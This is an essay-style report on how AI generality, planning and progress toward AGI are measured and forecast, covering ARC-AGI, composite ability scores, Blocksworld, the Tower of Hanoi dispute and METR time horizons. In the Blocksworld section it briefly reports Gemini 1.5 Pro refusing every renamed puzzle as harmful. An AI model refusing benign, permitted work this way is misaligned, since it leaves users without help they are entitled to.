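Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equal numbers of tasks at each level. System A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while System B solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve half of all tasks, but A's spread is 3.2 and B's is 6.5, so A counts as twice as general. This makes some sense, because A never fails a task that is easier than one it can solve.

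The measure can give weak systems oddly high generality scores. A system that solves only the tasks up to difficulty 1 has a spread of about 0.29 and counts as 11 times as general as A. Evaluators therefore need to look at the average score too. They also need a difficulty scale that applies to every task, and Chollet's framework doesn't provide one either.

Results on a broad sample of tasks can be used to predict performance on other tasks without any theory of intelligence, as long as the new tasks come from the same population. A model's results on the 55 semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3 are reasonable evidence of how it would do on another game by the same designers. They don't support the same kind of prediction about legal disputes or kitchen repairs, because the games weren't drawn from a population that includes those tasks.

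### Ten abilities in one score

Hendrycks and colleagues try to sample human mental abilities systematically. In October 2025 they defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They chose ten abilities, based mainly on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, and gave each a tenth of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) |
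|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

Problems like those in ARC count toward on-the-spot reasoning, so a perfect score on them could add at most 10 points to the total. GPT-5 lost a point in that category for adaptation. In a typical test of adaptation, people sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on whether each choice was right. This is much closer to learning an unfamiliar game than answering a history question is.

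Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests ask, for example, whether a system can recall the name of somebody it met the day before, or apply a format it learned earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the usual remedy, keeping an enormous amount of text in the current conversation, as a workaround that hides the weakness. It takes a lot of computation and does not scale to weeks of experience. The memory settings that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC games are similarly limited, because they preserve the history of one game but don't help the model retain what it learned for the next.

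The total depends on human grading of many tasks and on the choice of equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is only one reasonable option. Both models are also old by late 2026. The larger problem for studying transfer is that the score measures what a system can do, but not how it learned to do it. GPT-5's perfect result in mathematics could reflect help from its training in logic or extensive training in mathematics itself.

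### When an average hides a zero

An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* instead proposes a total that penalises uneven results.

Take two systems with three abilities each. One scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the other scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. Both have an average of 0.6. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root:

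$$\sqrt[3]{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.6, \qquad \sqrt[3]{1.0 \times 0.8 \times 0.0} = 0$$

A single zero reduces the geometric mean to zero, however good the other scores are. The ordinary average and the geometric mean belong to one family of formulas, in which a number p controls how severe the penalty is:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here s is the score in each of n abilities. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The paper averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-4 scores 7% by this measure, compared with an ordinary average of 27%. GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with an ordinary average that the paper gives as 58%.

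The results are sensitive to how the measure treats zeros. To keep the calculation from breaking down, it replaces each zero with 0.000001, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. GPT-5's geometric mean is therefore 16% instead of zero. With the same scores, a replacement of 0.01 would give a geometric mean of about 39%, and a replacement of one billionth would give about 8%. A real improvement on a single zero could also have a large effect. Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30% would add 3 points to the ordinary average but lift the geometric mean to about 55%.

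The paper also compares GPT-5's 24% with its ARC-AGI-2 results of 10% to 18% and takes the similarity as support. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things and there is no reason they should match. Leading models have since passed 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but to score that high across ten varied abilities, they would need to have no serious weakness in any of them, including long-term memory.

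A severe penalty for a missing ability is reasonable if the other abilities depend on it. A person who cannot form memories will struggle in most jobs, however well they reason. The penalty is less reasonable if a system can do without the ability. A deaf person scores zero for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that their general intelligence is close to zero.

### Comparing systems with a sample of people

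The framework by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind covers ten faculties and does not combine them into a single score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

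To evaluate a system, researchers would follow three steps:

1. They test it on many tasks for each faculty, using hidden questions that an independent body has checked.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. They calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

Beating the median person in all ten faculties is a higher standard for a system than it may seem. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half.

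This is still a plan. The paper's profiles are for imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a public contest to build the evaluations it needs.

Burnell and colleagues include learning as a separate faculty in their framework, which is an advantage over tests that only measure skills a system already has. But the framework would test a system together with its tools, so the result could depend heavily on the harness. They compare this to deciding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator, and suggest giving the human participants the same tools.

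### What each kind of definition can certify

Aguilera Briones compares five kinds of definition by what a system has to achieve to pass. The table summarises the main strengths and gaps he identifies.

| Kind of definition | What a pass would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance than people | The system does well at the chosen tasks | Failure at tasks that the person making the claim left out |
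| Economic | The system can replace workers | Abilities with no market value, and whether it won on cost or on skill |
| Levels of performance and breadth | Where the system stands on both scales | The result depends on tests that the framework does not supply |
| Human mental abilities | The system has no large gap across a fixed list | Whether it can handle conditions it was not prepared for |
| Skill acquisition | The system learns new tasks efficiently | Abilities outside the type of puzzle in the test |

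His evidence that AI systems failed the skill-acquisition standard, a contest score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, is now out of date.

Combining a test of skill acquisition with a test of many abilities would close some of these gaps, but it would not show whether learning in one domain helped in another. A system could pass both tests by learning each ARC game from scratch and getting its other abilities from separate training.

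### The case for adaptable specialists

Goldfeder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and their colleagues think generality is the wrong target. They prefer systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at any important task, even if each system then specialises. A system that predicts protein shapes does not also need to fold laundry, and they expect one built to do both to be worse at each.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main reason is that every system has limited resources. When one neural network learns several tasks, the tasks may compete for its capacity or push its weights in opposite directions, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which made major progress on protein structure because its developers designed it for that problem. They also note that some large language models send each piece of input to a specialised part of the network,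 which they regard as specialisation inside an apparently general system.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that people who deny human intelligence is general confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the brain extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can calculate. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn in principle, which doesn't show what anyone learns in a lifetime.

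The experiments on language models give mixed support for negative transfer. The 12.9-point loss in science after training on mathematics is an example of negative transfer. But in Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved science and coding scores, so learning several things does not always make a system worse at each of them.

Even if specialists do best at individual tasks, fast adaptation probably depends on transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems to acquire general knowledge from unlabelled data and to build world models, which predict how a situation will change. Both would speed up learning only because the same knowledge helps with many tasks. Researchers could test this using the group's preferred measure, the speed at which a system learns something new. They would record how long a system takes to reach a certain level in a new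 field, then repeat this with a copy that had no training in other fields. The difference between the two times would measure how much the earlier training helped.

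## How much planning do these tests measure?

A system that quickly learns how a new game works still has to decide what to do in it. The ARC grid puzzles require almost no planning, and the ARC games require some, but only in small worlds with fixed rules. Other tests measure planning more directly, and on some of them the best language models now rival specialised planning software. METR's time horizon, often quoted as a measure of how far AI can work on its own, measures how long tasks are but doesn't measure how new they are.

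### What counts as planning

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their effects. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes its basic form as finding a course of action that leads from a starting state to a desired one. A delivery driver plans when she loads the last customer's parcels first because she foresees that they would otherwise block the rest.

Planning means predicting where possible actions would lead and comparing them. It differs from inferring a rule, which means working out how something behaves from examples or experiments, and from carrying out a known procedure. Long division, for example, can take many steps but involves no such comparison.

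Solving an ARC grid puzzle mostly requires inferring a rule. In the puzzle with the grey cells, a solver who knows the rule can colour the rows in any order without making a later step impossible. Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have several steps that depend on each other, but the rule determines their order.

The ARC-AGI-3 games require planning. In CD82, the player has to turn the container and dip it in paint in the right order. Some plans are fairly long. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the sixth level of VC33 takes about 50 actions, while the first takes fewer than five. But the score counts the actions a player uses to explore as well as those that carry out the solution. A low score may therefore mean that the player never understood the game, which was the most common problem for the early models. Evaluators could measure planning separately by explaining the rules and the goal beforehand.

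The games are also easy to plan in. ARC Prize describes their rules as "deterministic", so a correct plan cannot fail through bad luck. The designers wanted people to be able to finish each game in about 20 minutes.

### Stacking blocks under strange names

The classic test of planning in language models uses Blocksworld, a set of problems about stacking blocks on a table. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The model receives these rules in writing, so it does not have to infer them.

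One small problem in PlanBench has four blocks. The red block is on the blue one, and the yellow block is on the orange one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one.

"Mystery" Blocksworld is the same problem with different words. The blocks become objects *a* to *d*. At the start, *a* craves *b*, *d* craves *c*, *b* and *c* have "planet", *a* and *d* have "province", and there is "harmony". The goal is for *c* to crave *a*. The available actions are attack, succumb, overcome and feast, and the prompt gives the exact requirements and effects of each.

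A solver can work backwards from the goal. Only "overcome" makes one object crave another, and it requires *c* to have "pain". Attacking *c* would give it pain, but *c* must first have "province". Feasting *d* from *c* gives *c* province but removes "harmony", which an attack also requires. Succumbing *d* restores harmony, so the solver can then attack *c* and use "overcome" to reach the goal.

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Effect that matters |
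|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Feast *d* from *c* | The orange block is clear (*c* has province) |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Succumb *d* | The hand is empty (harmony) |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack *c* | The hand holds the orange block (*c* has pain) |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Overcome *c* from *a* | Orange is on red (*c* craves *a*) |

Ordinary planning software treats the two versions as identical because it uses only the stated rules. GPT-4, however, solved 34.3% of 600 ordinary problems, but only 4.3% when they were written with misleading words and 2% with random strings of characters. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its success on the ordinary version probably came from matching familiar patterns.

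Later experiments supported this. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that no ordinary language model had reached 5% on the Mystery version. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange words back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model trained specifically to plan scored 0% on the renamed problems and tended to answer with the ordinary block-stacking actions.

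The misleading words cause their own problems because "attack" and "pain" already have meanings. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of the Mystery problems on the grounds that a reply would be harmful. Random strings avoid this problem, but GPT-4 did no better with them.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better. In September 2024 it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery version and 37.3% of a version with random strings. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 impossible problems, it correctly identified only 27 as impossible and produced complete but useless plans for 54.

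### Language models against planning software

These results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 new problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld, transport and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the usual PlanBench set. The models could not use tools, and separate software checked every plan. The current version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026.

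| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning software) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu is planning software that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more problems than Scorpion Maidu when the problems used ordinary names and slightly fewer when the names were random. Scorpion Maidu had at most 30 minutes per problem on one processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors. Scorpion Maidu still did much better in some domains, solving 31 of 45 problems about planetary rovers compared with Gemini's 16.

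Changing the names in a problem does not make it completely unfamiliar. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. For example, it identified Sokoban even though every word had changed. It never named the other four. With random names, its total fell by 7 in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition therefore does not seem to explain its success, although a model may use familiar methods without naming the domain.

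A more serious limitation is that any valid plan counts, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a well-known recipe: put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. The recipe always works and requires hardly any prediction. In the four-block example it takes six actions instead of four, because it moves the red block to the table unnecessarily. GPT-4 gave that same six-action plan in PlanBench. Following the recipe for hundreds of blocks takes impressive bookkeeping, but a test that required the shortest plan would reveal more about planning. Corrêa and colleagues say planning software still has a decisive advantage on such problems.

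The latest models look weaker on tests that use pictures. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about topology, meaning how shapes connect and enclose one another. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.5% on its reasoning tasks and 49.8% on its planning tasks, and every other model also did worse at planning. The planning tasks may simply have been harder. On the easy level, which people also took, Astra did better at planning (81.9%) than at reasoning (76.3%) and trailed people by about 18 points on both.

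A high score on a picture puzzle can also come from a skill other than the one the puzzle appears to test. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15% of mazes without reasoning and 92% with a small amount of it. According to the paper's full title, high accuracy on mazes "does not imply visual planning". BFS is breadth-first search, a standard method that checks every position one step away, then every position two steps away, and so on. A model that turns the picture into text and searches it this way is still planning, because it predicts where each move leads, but its score does not show that it can plan by looking at the picture.

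### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely when puzzles become complicated enough. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could vary. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limits.

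The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 moves and fifteen need 32,767.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, made three main objections:

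- The models may have run out of space or stopped early to save it. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13.
- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot do this with a boat for three, but the Apple team had counted the models' answers as failures.
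- Models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a reliable success rate.

The second objection was clearly right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles from a revised version. They also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the first objection explains less, because the models were already failing at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only a few thousand tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 required moves.

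In a follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

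Even so, failure at the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence about planning. The well-known recipe for the puzzle is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. A model that knows this recipe can solve the puzzle without planning, but it still has to avoid mistakes. With a 1% chance of error on each move, it would complete 255 moves correctly in only about 8% of attempts. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the recipe did not help, which suggests that the models had trouble following the steps rather than finding them. Success at writing Lawsen's program is also weak evidence of planning, because the models had almost certainly met the recipe in training.

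River Crossing is more informative than the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing were rare in its training data.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This takes nearly 200 crossings but very little planning, because the same pattern repeats throughout, with two pairs crossing and one pair bringing the boat back. The model had far more difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple pattern works.

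The dispute therefore exposed a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but it did not establish a lasting limit on the length of the plans models can write. GPT-5 later produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift-control problem in a study by Corrêa and colleagues. Lift control is a different kind of puzzle, so this result does not show that GPT-5 would solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks.

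### METR's time horizon

METR, the research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks by how long they take skilled people. Its tasks come mostly from software and related technical work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

1. It records or estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each task.
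2. It has the model attempt the tasks and records its successes and failures.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1 would complete 73% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks. Its horizon at an 80% success rate would be only 23 minutes, so the reported horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

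METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 it reported "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure has reached a form of saturation. METR also said the figures it published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June were not robust.

A horizon of 16 hours means that a model is estimated to complete half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though the model may finish them much faster. The estimate applies to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and mostly let software check the result, and not to everything people do in two working days.

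### Why length and novelty come apart

A time horizon can grow without any improvement at unfamiliar tasks. If every task consisted of familiar one-minute steps and one mistake ruined the result, a model that got 99% of steps right would have a 50% horizon of 69 minutes. Improving to 99.9% would raise the horizon to 11.5 hours, although the model would only have become more reliable at steps it could already do. Real agents can also correct mistakes, which would lengthen the horizon further.

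The number of steps is an equally poor guide to how much planning a task needs. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses problems whose shortest plans range from 2 to 63 actions. Its long plans for a robot with two grippers repeat a simple pattern, while some short Blocksworld plans are harder to find because progress towards one part of the goal interferes with another.

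A long time horizon does not guarantee success in a short, unfamiliar game. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours and wrote most of a C compiler, but it scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 games that people usually play for a few minutes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the comparison exaggerates how much worse it did on the games.

The table places some examples by both measures. "Familiar" means familiar to a model trained on large amounts of public text and code.

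| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Fixing a common programming error | An ARC-AGI-3 game in March 2026 |
| **Long** | Translating Bun into Rust | Writing a compiler for a processor that works on new principles |

Tasks can move from the right column to the left as developers train models on similar ones. METR's time horizon does not distinguish between the columns, so a rise could come from tasks in either. METR could sort its tasks by familiarity and fit a separate curve to each group. If the horizon were 16 hours for familiar tasks and one hour for unfamiliar ones, a single figure would omit most of what matters for general intelligence. But sorting the tasks would be difficult without access to the models' training data.

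### Choosing goals in an open world

None of these tests covers the kind of planning involved in starting a business. The owner has to decide what to sell, whom to hire and when to give up on an idea, and may not learn for months whether an early decision was a mistake. Blocksworld prompts include the goal. ARC-AGI-3 leaves it out, but each game has a winning condition that its designers chose, so "goal-setting" there means discovering that condition. A business owner has to choose among conflicting goals, such as growing quickly and avoiding debt.

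Other people also make plans. A guard in an ARC game follows fixed rules, so a player who has learned them can predict where it will go. But a competitor may cut its prices because the new business has opened, and a supplier may break a promise. The owner has to predict how they will respond, knowing that they are trying to predict the owner's actions too.

A realistic test of this would be slow and hard to repeat. Each attempt might take months, and two systems would not face the same conditions, because customers and competitors would react differently to each. A simulation would be faster and easier to repeat but less open-ended, because its designers would have to decide in advance how the world and the people in it behave.

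## What do scores on unfamiliar tasks say about when general intelligence will arrive?

ARC scores have shown AI getting better at unfamiliar tasks, but they have been a poor guide to when the next improvement would come. The largest jumps surprised even the people who designed the tests. Using the scores to forecast AGI is harder still, because a forecaster also has to decide how much of the progress still needed for AGI the tests measure.

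### Did ARC predict the rise of reasoning models?

In a passage headed "Predictive power", *ARC-AGI-3* argues that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low from 2019 to 2024, while developers trained language models on more and more data, and rose when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. ARC Prize (2025) had already claimed that ARC-AGI-1 was the only test to pinpoint the moment when AI moved "beyond pure memorization".

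In June 2024, Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted larger language models alone would solve ARC, and so far he has been right. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models without added reasoning still did badly on the first version of ARC in March 2026.

But someone can know that one method will fail without knowing which method will work, or when. Patel asked why the best language model shouldn't saturate the test within a year, and Chollet replied that only experiment could settle it. Six months later o3, a language model trained to reason, scored 88%. Scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, and at that rate they would have reached 88% in about 2090. Chollet called the result surprising and said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

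The change also appeared on the renamed Blocksworld problems, where OpenAI's first reasoning model far surpassed ordinary language models in September 2024, three months before o3's ARC result.

*ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for the second version, linking its rising scores in 2025 to the reasoning that made coding agents useful. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote this in 2026, after the agents had succeeded. The Foundation also suspects that developers' training data included many puzzles like those in both versions. If so, some of the rise came from practice, and the scores measure reasoning less precisely than the claim suggests.

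On this record, ARC scores are what economists call a coincident indicator, because they rise along with AI capabilities rather than before them. They can help judge whether a new model is a real advance, which people often dispute, but they give little warning of advances to come.

### How long each version lasted

The table shows the time from each launch to the first known score above 85%, the accuracy ARC Prize required for its grand prize on the grid puzzles. The launch dates of the second and third versions come from ARC Prize's blog.

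| Version | Launch | First known score above 85% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3, December 2024 | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | GPT-5.6, July 2026, or an earlier model | At most 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Just over five months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | Not reached by Astra, which scored 62.7% | More than five months |

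The three periods are not comparable, so they don't show that progress has become about twelve times as fast. Few people worked on the first version in its early years. Prizes rose from $20,000 in the 2020 contest to more than $1 million in the 2024 contest. ARC Prize also publicly released three of the third version's games for a trial contest in July 2025, before the official launch. Counted from then, the third version lasted almost 14 months, not much less than the second.

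The choice of threshold also affects when a test counts as beaten. In the statement that Willison quotes, Chollet says o3 scored about 76% on the first version within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs. It passed 85% only when it used 172 times as much computing power, so the test would have remained unbeaten for longer if the limit had applied.

Extending the trend leads to absurd results. If every future version lasted a third as long as the one before, they would together last about two and a half months. ARC Prize could not build them that quickly, since it needed eight months to get from the trial games to the finished third version.

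Under Chollet's criterion of December 2024, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A test's lifetime is how long AI takes to solve it, so lifetimes also leave out what matters most under this criterion, which is whether people can find another such test. After AI solves a test in a month, people might find a new one within a week or never.

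### Why a steady gain can look like a sudden jump

The ARC-AGI-3 scoring rules make early progress look small and late progress look large, because they square a system's efficiency relative to people and give later levels more weight. In this invented example, a game has five levels, and each new model finishes one more level than the last and is 20 percentage points more efficient.

| Model | Levels finished | Efficiency on those levels | Score without the square | Actual score |
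|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 24.0% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 80% | 53.3% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second and fifth models each make the same advance in levels and efficiency over the model before them, but the second scores only 3 points higher than the first, while the fifth scores 57 points higher than the fourth. The real scores rose similarly, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% for Astra in the Standard harness.

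Despite the resemblance, the real gains may not have been steady. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play the levels they finish at about human efficiency. If a model does so on every level it finishes, squaring changes almost nothing, and a jump in the score means that the model suddenly finished many more levels.

At the opposite extreme, suppose Sol and Astra had each finished every level at a constant efficiency. Because the scoring squares efficiency, their scores would correspond to efficiencies of 28% and 79%, and the eightfold rise in score would reflect a less than threefold rise in efficiency. The actual results probably fall between the two extremes. A forecaster would learn more from how many levels each model finished and how many actions it used than from the total score.

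### Forecasts checked against events

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but Astra's results proved it wrong. This mistake is more interesting than a wrong date because it was about how AI would learn. ARC Prize had assumed that the ability to understand a game would develop separately from the ability to understand it quickly, but the leading models mostly gained both at once.

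One prediction made in the week of the launch was that scores would start to climb only at the end of 2026 or in 2027. Opus 5 passed 30% in July. That month, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto extended the chart's trend line and projected saturation by the end of the year. Astra reached saturation in September, using its developer's memory features.

Alberto had an advantage over anyone forecasting in March, because by July there was a trend to extend. In March every leading model scored below 1%, and a score near zero doesn't show whether a model is close to understanding the games or far from it. Forecasts are therefore least reliable just after a new test comes out, which is also when low scores attract the most attention.

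Some forecasts came true without showing much foresight. In its December 2025 review of the year, ARC Prize predicted that refinement methods would push AI reasoning further in 2026. They probably did, but almost any improvement would have fit the forecast. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted more specifically that the most general ideas from harness research would become part of the developers' own services. The memory features behind Astra's top score fit this prediction, although OpenAI had built them for its products, not for the games.

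### Chollet's dates for AGI

In the 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet explains in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet thought language models were drawing money away from better approaches. Chollet later shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

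When the third test launched, Semafor reported that Chollet would regard any rapid rise in scores as real progress towards AGI. He kept to this when the rise came. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article based on The Decoder's reporting, says that he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast for AGI closer, but it doesn't give the forecast year.

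It would be a mistake to halve his five years, because progress on the games may have been twice as fast as he expected without equally fast progress on everything else. His revisions carry some weight because he has moved his date earlier despite long doubting that language models would lead to AGI. But he is only one forecaster, and he runs the test that led him to revise his date.

Other people drew different conclusions from the same result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the claims made for language models, called the ARC success impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He and Brockman disagree more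 about how much of general intelligence the games require than about what Astra did in them.

### Turning "general intelligence" into tasks

A public forecast needs a rule for deciding whether it came true, so forecasters replace "general intelligence" with a list of tasks. One of the best-known lists is from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. To count as the first general AI system in its question, a single system must meet four criteria. At the end of 2024, the AI researcher Marcus agreed on another list for a bet with Miles Brundage, a fellow researcher who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027.

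The table includes all four Metaculus criteria and four of the ten tasks in the bet.

| List | Task | Does it test unfamiliarity? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it | Partly, because the judges can invent new questions |
| Metaculus | Assemble a large model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions | Very little, because the rules name the kind of kit in advance |
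| Metaculus | Average 90% on a public set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | No |
| Metaculus | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a public set of programming tasks | No |
| Bet | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Yes |
| Bet | Follow the plot of a film it has not seen before | Partly, because the film is new but the kind of task is not |
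| Bet | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Only if the program needs unfamiliar methods |
| Bet | Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize with little human help | Yes, but hardly any people could do it |

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900 forecasters. This figure is older than the Astra result, so it does not show how forecasters reacted to that result. The system must also meet all four criteria, so the forecast depends on the hardest one. Someone who expects AI to learn as efficiently as people by 2028 could still answer 2032 because they expect the model car criterion, which depends on robot hands, to take longer.

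Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which has easier criteria and had a median forecast of August 2028 on the same date. One criterion comes closer to Chollet's idea because it limits practice. The system must explore all of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. But people have been publishing guides to the game for decades, so a language model's training data probably includes a good deal of information about it.

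The bet puts more emphasis on unfamiliar tasks, and its video game item is close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures. But ARC's games are turn-based and use small grids, while commercial games often require quick reactions and the ability to follow a complicated picture. The programming item depends heavily on the requirement that the code be bug-free. The agents that produced the C compiler and the Bun translation wrote far more than 10,000 lines, but both programs had bugs.

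Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that in September Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria. Marcus has an interest in a low count, but judges will decide the bet. Brundage must give $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus must give $2,000 if Brundage wins. On money alone, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he put his chances above 91%. He may have had other reasons, such as encouraging people to make clear predictions.

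### The charge of moving goalposts

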